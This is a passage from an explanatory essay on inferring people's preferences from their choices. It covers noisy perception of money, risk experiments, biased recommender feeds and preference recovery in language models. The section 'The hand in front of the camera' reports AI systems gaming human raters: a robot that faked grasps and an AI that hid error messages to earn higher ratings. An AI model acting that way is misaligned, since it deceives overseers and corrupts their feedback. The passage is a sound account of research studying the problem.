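In their model, a person can take a sure amount *C* or a gamble that pays *X* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The person's impression of *X* is a number *r*<sub>X</sub>, equal to ln *X* plus random noise with variance ν², and *r*<sub>C</sub> is the matching impression of *C*. The person expects the logarithms of both amounts to follow the same bell curve, with variance σ². Shrinkage then applies to the logarithms. The expected prize, given the impression, is exp(α + β*r*<sub>X</sub>), and the expected sure amount is exp(α + β*r*<sub>C</sub>), with the same constant α. Someone who wants the most money on average takes the gamble when

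$$p\,e^{\alpha+\beta r_X} > e^{\alpha+\beta r_C}, \quad\text{or}\quad r_X-r_C > \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The noise is as likely to favor one option as the other, so the person takes the gamble exactly half the time when

$$\frac{X}{C}=\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With an even chance and β = 0.8, this ratio is 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, because shrinkage makes a prize 2.4 times as large as the sure amount seem only twice as large. If the sure amount is $10, the prize must be above about $23.80 for the person to take the gamble more than half the time. With perfect perception, the threshold would be $20.

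An analyst who assumes that people perceive amounts accurately will attribute the same choices to a preference. If an amount *x* has a utility of *x*<sup>0.8</sup>, the person is indifferent when 0.5*X*<sup>0.8</sup> = *C*<sup>0.8</sup>, which gives the same ratio of 2.4. The analyst concludes that each extra dollar matters less to this person than the one before, and that the person therefore dislikes risk, although the person in the model does not.

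The two explanations can predict the same probability for every choice. This happens if random noise multiplies the analyst's utilities, because taking logarithms then turns the analyst's formula into the one above. But the explanations lead to different advice. Suppose a helper has to choose for the person between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $22. By the analyst's formula the sure $10 is better, but the gamble is worth $11 on average. A helper who follows that formula for a thousand such choices gives up about $1,000 that the person would have wanted.

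The error reverses for losses. Someone who faces a sure loss of *C* or an even chance of losing *X* will usually gamble until *X* is about 2.4 times *C*, because the larger loss seems smaller than it is. The analyst will infer that the person likes risk. Khaw and colleagues' model also accounts for a puzzle that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. In one version, people imagine a gift of $1,000, then choose between a further $500 for sure and an even chance of a further $1,000. In the other, they imagine a gift of $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people took the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. No fixed preference about final wealth can explain both answers. In the model, people care only about final wealth, but they form separate, imprecise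 impressions of the gift, the gain and the loss.

### Twenty students and a 58% chance

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a gamble. The gamble always had a 58% chance of paying, and the amounts weren't round, which discouraged exact arithmetic. The six sure amounts ran from $5.55 to $31.40, each about 1.4 times the one before, and the gamble's prize ranged from one to four times the sure amount. Each choice came up repeatedly in random order so the researchers could measure how often a student took the gamble, as vision scientists do when they repeat an image.

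The model predicts that choices depend only on the ratio of the two amounts. When Khaw and colleagues plotted choices against this ratio, the curves for the six sure amounts nearly coincided, although the curve for $31.40 was somewhat flatter. This pattern is hard to explain by money mattering less to people as they get richer. A gain of a few dollars barely changes anyone's wealth, so on that explanation people should be almost neutral toward risk in very small gambles. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that someone whose utility of wealth curved sharply enough to explain refusing small bets would also refuse extremely favorable large ones.

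Khaw and colleagues also compared their model with versions of power utility that add noise to the utilities. The data favored their model over the closest rival by a factor of more than 10²⁶. This is strong evidence about the form of the noise, but it doesn't show that the bias comes from perception, because power utility with multiplicative noise would have fit equally well.

Better evidence comes from differences between people. In the model, one quantity, ν, makes choices both more random and more cautious. The students whose choices were noisier also tended to look more averse to risk, which there would be no reason to expect if caution were a separate taste. Garcia and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern, and could predict both traits from how imprecisely people compared clouds of dots. As the model predicts, several studies have found that people take fewer risks when they have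 to keep a list of letters or numbers in mind. But one study that Khaw and colleagues cite found that this extra load made choices more random and produced only a small, statistically insignificant increase in caution.

A shrink factor of 0.8 is only an illustration. In a 1951 experiment, one participant was indifferent between keeping 5 cents and paying it for an even chance of about 10.7 cents. That prize is 7% larger than a fair bet would offer, which corresponds to a β just above 0.9. In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people what they would pay for a lottery, and found that the amount at stake affected how cautiously or adventurously people priced it.

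The model may be right about perception, but it also relies on the normative assumption that people want as much money as possible on average. If some of the students' caution was a real preference, a helper who attributed all of it to imprecise perception would take risks the students didn't want.

### Errors that fade and errors that harden

More evidence corrects some illusions. An observer who takes enough measurements of a faint pattern can judge its speed accurately, because averaging *n* independent measurements reduces the noise variance to ν²/*n*. If σ and ν are equal, β rises from 0.5 with one measurement to 0.8 with four and 0.99 with a hundred.

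The corresponding preference illusion makes a person's tastes look too much like everyone else's. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues explain that recommendation systems need many observations, so they have trouble with niche and new items and favor popular ones. They write that without considerable engineering, such a system would recommend Harry Potter to someone reading *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*. A longer record of this reader's choices would reduce the error, as long as the system sometimes offers something less popular.

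More data doesn't correct an error in the forward model. Repeating a sonar ping doesn't fix a wrong value for the speed of sound, and likewise an analyst who assumes that people perceive money accurately will keep finding an exponent of 0.8. With a hundred times as many choices, the margin of error will be a tenth as wide but still centered around 0.8.

Kleinberg et al. give an example from baseball, where the rulebook provides the right answer. It defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the pitches that umpires call strikes form an irregular oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle. A robot umpire that learned from these calls would learn the oval, and data from more games would only make its estimate of the oval more precise.

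The table sorts preference illusions by the assumption that fails.

| Assumption | Case | Direction of the error | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person is like most people | popular books and films | toward average tastes | fades |
| People perceive their options accurately | small gambles | too much dislike of risk for gains, too much liking for it with losses | hardens |
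| Choices reflect considered wants | Facebook's News Feed | toward whatever people do without thinking | hardens |
| People know what they are choosing | raters who see only part of an AI's work | toward whatever looks good | hardens, and training can make it worse |
| A person has one stable set of wants | watch lists and evening viewing | toward the wants that were in charge at the time | hardens, unless the data cover other moments |

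### A feed built from quick clicks

A social media feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, which serves users well if engagement is a sign of what they want on reflection. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines a case where that assumption fails. Research has found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones and can lead to behavior that people don't consciously want. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions may therefore attribute more prejudice to its users than they would endorse.

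The researchers first tested this by having people choose among movie reviews. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, people favored their own group, especially when assigned to choose in a hurry. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices. Bias was also easier to detect in the recommender than in the choices themselves.

Agan and colleagues then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. News Feed was biased against posts by friends outside the user's own group. For example, white users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions.

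Kleinberg et al. add that the bias in News Feed remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked directly how much they wanted to see particular posts, users seemed to value posts by friends from both groups equally.

The comparison between the two algorithms doesn't prove that haste caused the difference, because the algorithms do different jobs and probably differ in other ways. The randomized experiment supports that explanation more directly, but it took place outside Facebook. People may also have understated their preference for their own group in the survey, out of reluctance to admit it. If so, the gap between what the feed showed and what people wanted was smaller than it appeared.

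Collecting more clicks won't correct this kind of error, and the ranking can make it worse. Suppose a user values two groups of friends equally but, when scrolling quickly, gives 55% of their clicks to the first group's posts. The algorithm moves that group to the top of the feed. If a post gets twice as many clicks at the top as it would lower down, the first group's share rises to 71% (110 of every 155 clicks). As clicks accumulate, they consistently indicate a preference that the user doesn't hold, and much of that evidence comes from the algorithm's own ranking.

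Kleinberg et al. describe a similar error about variety. People tend to explore less than is good for them, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy something new. An algorithm that learns from those choices offers them more of the same, which gives them fewer chances to show they would like anything else.

### The hand in front of the camera

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems do. A rating reveals what the rater wants only if the rater knows what happened. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's judgments of short video clips. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters wanted a grasp and preferred the clips that seemed to show one. A program that assumes the raters knew what happened will infer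 that they want a hand in front of the camera.

The raters' assumption was reasonable. In the stage-set workshop, the metalworker's bent pieces matched the customer's picture from only one viewpoint, and people rarely see a scene from such a viewpoint by accident. But the robot's position was not an accident, because training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp and so favored the rare arrangement that fooled the viewer. A prior that is right about most scenes offers little protection against a process that searches for the scenes where it is wrong. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

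The same thing can happen when raters see only the end of a long task. Suppose an AI system installs software and succeeds half the time. If it leaves error messages visible, raters give each success a 1 and each failure a 0, for an average of 0.5. If it hides the messages, every attempt looks clean, and raters who believe that a clean screen means success nine times out of ten will give every attempt 0.9. The software still works only half the time, but the higher ratings make it look as if people strongly prefer hidden error messages. Collecting more ratings of the same screens would only strengthen the evidence for this false preference.

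Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that raters judge an AI by what they believe happened, while the training program treats their ratings as if they had seen everything. If the resulting AI falls short of the best possible behavior, it must do at least one of two things. It may lead raters to overestimate its work more than the best behavior would, for example by hiding errors. Or it may sacrifice quality to keep raters from underestimating its work, for example by spending time on a detailed log that nobody needs. The ratings therefore undervalue good work that raters can't see, as well as overvaluing bad work that looks good.

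Some of the error disappears if the program models what the raters could see and what they believed about the rest. But Lang and colleagues also found cases in which several reward functions still fit the ratings equally well. The program may also be wrong about the raters' beliefs, as the observer was about the bus rider who hadn't heard about the roadworks.

### The watch list and the evening

The Facebook user had one considered preference that quick clicks didn't reveal. Sometimes, though, a person has two conflicting preferences, and it isn't clear that either is a mistake. Morewedge and colleagues describe people who fill their Netflix watch lists with highbrow films, then spend their evenings on the lighter shows that the algorithm recommends. They call the first choice a "should" and the second a "want". An algorithm that learns from what people stream will learn their wants, because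 it records their choices when the immediate reward counts most. An algorithm that learned only from watch lists would make the opposite error and recommend films that people admire but never start.

Morewedge and colleagues consider people who save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of their present pay. An algorithm given data from only the first arrangement would infer a strong preference for saving, while one given data from only the second would infer a weak one. More data from the same arrangement would strengthen either inference. Data from both would reveal the conflict, but wouldn't show how much these people really want to save.

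The smart pantry's owner had decided to keep only small bags in the house, but other people may never have settled what they want. Someone who puts a documentary on their watchlist and then watches a comedy may want to become a person who likes documentaries, or may just want a comedy after work. An observer who assumes one stable self has to treat one of these wants as noise.

People's wants can also change after an observer has recorded them. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterward, they spent 22% less time on the site than they otherwise would have and reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the earlier use was habit, but people may have wanted to use the site that much until the break changed what they wanted. Either way, a forecast based on their old behavior would have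 been about 28% too high. An observer could correct the forecast using records from after the break, but couldn't tell from those records whether the earlier use had been a mistake.

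## How can a false reading be caught when nothing measures preference directly?

A vision scientist can check someone's judgment of a gray card by using a photometer to compare the card's luminance with that of a white standard under the same light. The comparison gives the card's reflectance, regardless of how the card looks to anyone. No instrument measures preferences this way, so nobody can go back and measure what the Facebook users wanted before their four weeks away.

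People can also change because something is modeling them. A card stays the same gray while someone measures it, but a pantry owner who learns that the pantry treats every snack as evidence of preference may start hiding Doritos in the car. If the pantry keeps stocking chips, the owner may also come to like them more. The pantry's first estimate will then look correct, although it was wrong at first.

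### Why good predictions aren't enough

A model can correctly forecast what someone does next and still be wrong about what they want, because rival explanations can make the same forecasts. Explaining choices by a dislike of risk or by a blurred sense of amounts gave identical probabilities for every gamble. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the program that predicted behavior best was among the worst at inferring rewards.

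In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, lifespan and other respects. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The survey results were not yet public, so the model couldn't have copied the answers.

A model can gain part of this advantage without any insight into individuals. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random person 70% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in roughly 86% to 92% of pairs. Its implied values for a longer life and for hardship at work were also within 50% of the values implied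 by people's choices.

All of these comparisons are with other choices, so a model can be rewarded for learning people's mistakes. If most readers give too little thought to ten extra years at the end of a long story, for example, a model that learns to do the same will score better. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, warn that an algorithm that predicts people's mistakes more accurately may simply amplify them. A useful test therefore has to change something that would affect the behavior under one explanation but not under another.

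### Taking the risk out of a gamble

People saw illusions in Murray's figures even though the paper was evenly lit, so the lighting differences they seemed to allow for existed only in their interpretation. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, similarly removed the risk from gambles and checked whether people's apparent attitudes to risk disappeared.

Oprea's participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. When the set was a lottery, a participant who acquired it got the contents of one box opened at random. When it was a "mirror", the participant got the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. To measure how much someone valued a set, Oprea offered choices between the set and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, and noted where the person switched to the sure amount. A lottery has no single correct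 value because people may like or dislike risk, but valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

With lotteries, people showed the usual *fourfold pattern*. They paid too much, relative to the average payoff, for a small chance of a gain and too little for a large one, and did the reverse with losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory* explains this by assuming that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. But the pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors, which involve no probabilities. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People who showed these patterns strongly with lotteries also tended to show them strongly with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake people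 make when a value is hard to work out.

If he is right, a helper that respects this apparent taste is acting on a mistake. But Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, found that 75% of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. About 3% did so in earlier studies.

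Confused people might treat a mirror as a lottery. Careless people can also produce the fourfold pattern, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose answers can run from $0 to $25, a fifth of people answer at random, and everyone else gives the average payoff. Random answers average $12.50, so the average valuation of a 10% chance of $25 rises from $2.50 to $4.50, and the average valuation of a 90% chance falls from $22.50 to $20.50. Carelessness could also explain the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since someone who is careless with one is probably careless with the other.

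Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the median hides the errors, because if slightly more than half of people value a mirror correctly, the median is exactly right whatever the others do. Among people who had made no comprehension errors, the *mean* valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of the individual errors went that way. He also argued that the questions were meant to train people, and that people made fewer errors as they worked through them.

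The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because carelessness could produce the same lean. In the fourfold tasks, answers spread evenly over the scale would err in that direction between 75% and 90% of the time. Both sides could be partly right about the data if most people who understood the mirrors valued them correctly and a minority made errors like those prospect theory describes.

### What happens when people know there is no risk

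*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method itself in a larger set of experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between options such as a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The average payoffs always differed by $1, and the sure amount was higher half the time, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose it 50% of the time. In the riskless version, the second option paid its average for certain, but participants had to calculate that amount.

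The table shows how often people chose the sure amount, or its counterpart in the riskless version.

| Version of the experiment | Gambles | Riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 76% | 64% |
| People described each option's payoffs before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Reminders that the riskless tasks had no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Format like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Format like Oprea's, with reminders | 76% | 53% |

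Caution in the gambles hardly varied, but apparent caution in the riskless tasks shrank once people had help seeing that there was no risk. People's descriptions of the options suggest that some of this caution came from mistaking riskless options for risky ones. When people described a riskless option as risky, they chose the "safe" one 71% of the time, compared with 53% otherwise. Even with reminders, people still made many mistakes in the riskless tasks, but the mistakes no longer leaned much toward caution.

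Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's reply that comprehension errors merely identify inattentive people who take the same shortcuts everywhere. If that were so, people without such errors should have been less cautious in the gambles too, but they were slightly more cautious. People who made comprehension errors were also more likely to misdescribe the options later, even after receiving corrections.

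These experiments measured caution over small stakes and a related anomaly, so they don't directly settle what causes the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. They also don't show that caution is a genuine taste. In one experiment, 82% of people said they had done calculations in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% in the gambles, so removing the risk changed how people reached their answers. Khaw and colleagues' explanation, that people rely on a rough impression of the amounts, could therefore be true of the gambles even if the riskless tasks show no sign of it.

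### Separating noise from taste

A more direct way to test that explanation is to keep the risk the same and make the amounts harder to perceive, as vision scientists do when they lower the contrast of a moving pattern. In Khaw and colleagues' model, a person with a shrink factor of 0.8 finds an even chance of winning about $23.80 as attractive as a sure $10. Doubling the variance of the noise lowers the factor to 0.67 and raises the prize needed to match the sure $10 to $28.30. If the person simply dislikes risk, extra noise should make the choices more erratic but leave that prize at $23.80.

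Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, derive a similar prediction for probabilities. They argue that because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, noisy estimates get pushed away from both ends, which makes small chances seem larger and large ones smaller. Changing the noise should then change the distortion both when people gamble and when they judge a probability. The judgment task involves no risky choice, so a matching change there would be hard to attribute to preference.

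The way a question is asked can itself add noise to the answers. *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) models how the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a list of prices distorts the value people state. Making the amounts harder to read may also make this comparison harder, so it helps to repeat the test with simple choices between two options.

Another approach is to estimate noise and preferences together, then check the noise estimate separately. Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf did this in 2022 with tasks in which people use a cursor to follow a moving target on a screen. The cursor may trail behind because the person can't see the target well, has an unsteady hand, expects the target to move differently, or doesn't think following it more closely is worth the effort. The last reason is a preference, and an analysis that ignores it will underestimate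 how well people see.

Straub and Rothkopf used *inverse optimal control*, a method close to IRL. It assumes that people move as well as possible given their noisy senses, imprecise movements, beliefs about the target and dislike of effort, and it finds the values of these four factors that best explain the movements. Straub and Rothkopf first used it to recover known values from simulated people. They then applied it to published tracking data for which ordinary visual tests had already measured how precisely people could locate the target. Effort hardly matters in those tests, because people only say which of two things they see. Allowing for effort and the other factors brought the tracking estimates of precision closer to those from the visual tests.

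Suppose a person's cursor typically misses by 3 millimeters, and a visual test puts their visual error at 2 millimeters. If the sources of error are independent, vision accounts for 4 of the 9 square millimeters of variance. The other 5 come from the hand, the person's beliefs and their reluctance to move. The visual test limits how much of the error the preference has to explain, but it can't confirm the estimate of the preference.

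### Planting preferences to see if they come back

Computer-generated scenes let researchers test a vision program against reflectances they chose themselves. Similarly, researchers can give an agent known preferences and try to infer them from its behavior. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with three language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*.

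They wrote 24 profiles in ordinary language, 23 of which had a definite target. A profile might tell the model to care only about its own earnings, or equally about money and the environment. The models then played three short games with a partner whose strategy they knew:

- In a public goods game, contributing raised total earnings but cost the contributor.
- In a collective-risk game, low contributions exposed both players to a loss.
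- In a common-pool game, overuse depleted a shared resource.

The models also answered 15 sets of simpler questions that economists and psychologists use to measure such preferences.

Abels and colleagues estimated the weights each model gave to money, equality and the environment, and how much of the weight on money went to the partner's earnings. Their forward model started from noisy rationality and allowed for short-sightedness, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional random choices. The table shows how well the estimates matched the instructions overall, and the average environment weight recovered from models told to care only about the environment, which should be 1.

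| Source of the estimate | Correlation with the instructions | Weight on the environment (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk game | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Common-pool game | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Question sets | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Despite the high correlations, the games did not separate intermediate preferences well, though they usually recovered extreme ones clearly. The average estimate was 0.47 for models told to give money a weight of one third and 0.48 for models told to give it one half. The common-pool game recovered less than half of the intended weight on the environment. It may be a poor test of that weight, because restraint there can protect a player's own earnings as well as the resource.

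Unlike a painted card, which has the reflectance its maker gave it, a language model may not adopt the preferences in its instructions. When an estimate differs from the instructed preferences, the inference may be wrong or the model may not have adopted them. Abels and colleagues predicted new choices better by estimating the preferences than by assuming the instructed ones, even after refitting everything else. Estimates from one game also generally matched those from another about as well as the instructions did. This suggests that the language models consistently acted on something other than their instructions, although a flaw in the forward model that recurred in every game could produce the same results. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making together doesn't guarantee a unique separation of the two.

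When the models had no profile, their answers to the question sets implied that they cared about a partner's earnings as much as their own, but their play implied that they hardly cared about the partner at all. Nobody had assigned them a preference, so there was no way to tell which estimate was right.

Researchers can know preferences for certain in simulated agents they program, as Chan and colleagues did, but they then also choose the agents' mistakes. Passing such a test shows only that a method can recover preferences from people who err in the ways the researchers anticipated. The test is still worth running first, because a method that fails it should not be used to interpret real people's behavior.

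### Asking people to think again

Someone who doubts that the two checks in Adelson's figure have the same luminance can cover everything else and look again. People can also reconsider their choices. Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms should help people toward *reflective equilibrium*, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. They use it for what a person would choose after carefully processing all the information available at the time. In their notation,

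$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X),$$

where *D* is the actual decision, *D*\* is the considered one, and *X* stands for the person's tastes and circumstances. Taking choices at face value assumes that ε is zero. A policy that pushes everyone to save more assumes that ε has the same sign for everyone. A typical recommendation system assumes that the errors average out. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow for errors that differ from person to person.

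New information can expose a false reading. In New York City, for example, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offense failed to appear in court. The system treated them as people who wanted to stay away and threatened them with arrest. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. The new form gave nobody a new reason to want to go, so at least some of the earlier absences had not reflected a wish to stay away, though the rest remain unexplained.

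For cases without such a clear cause of confusion, Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a decision is stable. An algorithm would give a small random sample of users a different framing or a rival suggestion. If users kept to their decisions, that would be some evidence that they had reached reflective equilibrium. The researchers call this test imperfect and have not yet run it.

The stability of a choice can mislead, because someone with a firm misconception won't change their choice, while someone who is nearly indifferent may switch at the slightest prompt without having made a mistake. In the noise experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, an arbitrary question set people's prices, yet the prices then looked orderly. A persuasive algorithm could similarly lead people to a choice they would defend afterward. Deciding which prompts help people think and which push them toward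 an answer also requires a normative assumption.

Asking people how sure they are of a choice doesn't solve the problem of catching false readings. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in some of their choices. For half of the gambles, a top reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. A top reason implied that they thought they might have chosen badly only 22% of the time. In the riskless tasks that figure was 52%, so the meaning of low confidence depended on the task.

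Checking whether people understand their options is more reliable. People who correctly described the gambles were more cautious than those who didn't, which counts against the idea that the caution came from misreading the odds or prizes. But the same check missed a substantial share of the plain errors in the riskless tasks.

### Vision scientists can't see a prior either

A photometer can check what an observer says about a card, but it can't measure the observer's prior. Vision scientists have to infer priors, such as the expectation that light comes from above, from people's responses. Vacher, Meso and colleagues (2016) call this "inverse Bayesian inference" in *Bayesian Modeling of Motion Perception using Dynamical Stochastic Textures* and note that it is ill-posed.

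The expectation of slow motion shows why. Suppose an observer's measurement *m* of a pattern's speed has noise variance σ², and the logarithm of the observer's prior falls by *a* for each extra unit of speed. The most probable speed *v* is the one that maximizes

$$-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - av, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \hat v = m - a\sigma^2.$$

The pattern appears slower by *a*σ². If it seems 2 units too slow, *a* could be 0.5 and σ² could be 4, or *a* could be 2 and σ² could be 1. The bias determines only the product, as the cake choices did.

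The scatter in people's answers helps to separate the prior from the noise. When two patterns have the same contrast, the prior slows both equally, so we can estimate σ² from the errors people make in comparing them. Suppose the estimates are 4 at low contrast and 1 at high contrast. If a low-contrast pattern then seems 1.5 units slower than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed, (4 − 1)*a* = 1.5, so *a* = 0.5. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli combined biases and scatter in this way in 2006. Vacher and colleagues explain that Stocker and Simoncelli also had to assume that the prior was smooth, so that they could fit its slope one stretch at a time.

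Vacher and colleagues restricted the possible priors further and generated moving textures from a mathematical model, so they could calculate how much information about speed each texture contained. Textures with finer detail seemed to move faster. In their fitted observer model, this happened because there was less noise and therefore less pull toward slow speeds. The calculated information changed in a compatible way, which gave them a partial check that didn't depend on participants' responses.

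The separation fails if the scatter has another source. Someone who sometimes presses the wrong button will seem to have noisier vision, and the inferred prior will be too shallow. It can also fail if the observer's loss function is unknown, because people may report low speeds when overestimates are penalized more than underestimates, even if they don't expect slow motion. In 2014 Luigi Acerbi, Wei Ji Ma and Sethu Vijayakumar showed that different combinations of prior, noise and loss can produce practically indistinguishable responses. They developed a way to test an experimental design for this problem before collecting data. Some designs for judging time intervals separated these three components much better than others, while the inferred expectation of slow motion was fairly robust.

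Vision scientists can also influence what an error costs people by paying them for accuracy. An observer of preferences who does this can no longer answer part of the original question, because the payments change how much outcomes are worth to the person, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

### When the tests don't decide

An observer may have no test that can separate two explanations. Considering both can then lead to a different action than picking the likelier one. Suppose the smart pantry assigns a 60% probability to its owner simply wanting chips and a 40% probability to the owner giving in to temptation. The table gives invented values for what it might order.

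| | The owner wants chips | The owner is giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Large bag | 2 | −4 |
| Small bag | 1 | 1 |

A pantry that used only the likelier explanation would order the large bag. But averaged over both explanations, the large bag is worth −0.4 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4) and the small bag is worth 1, so a pantry that used both would order the small one.

The pantry could also ask the owner whether they want chips. If the answer were always right, the pantry could order the better bag each time and get an average value of 1.6, so asking would be worthwhile as long as the interruption lowered that value by less than 0.6. But an answer that is right only 75% of the time doesn't help here, because even a "yes" raises the chance that the owner really wants chips to only 82%. At that chance, the large bag has a value of just 0.9, below the 1.0 the pantry can get without asking. The answer has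 to be right more than about 77% of the time before it should change the order.

No instrument can measure how reliable the owner's answer is, and the answer may depend on where the owner is when asked. The pantry can ask once in the shop and once on the sofa. If the answers differ, it should keep ordering the small bag, since an owner who wants more can easily say so. The −4 in the table is also a value judgment, because it counts giving in as a harm. An owner who disagrees should be able to see that number and change it.
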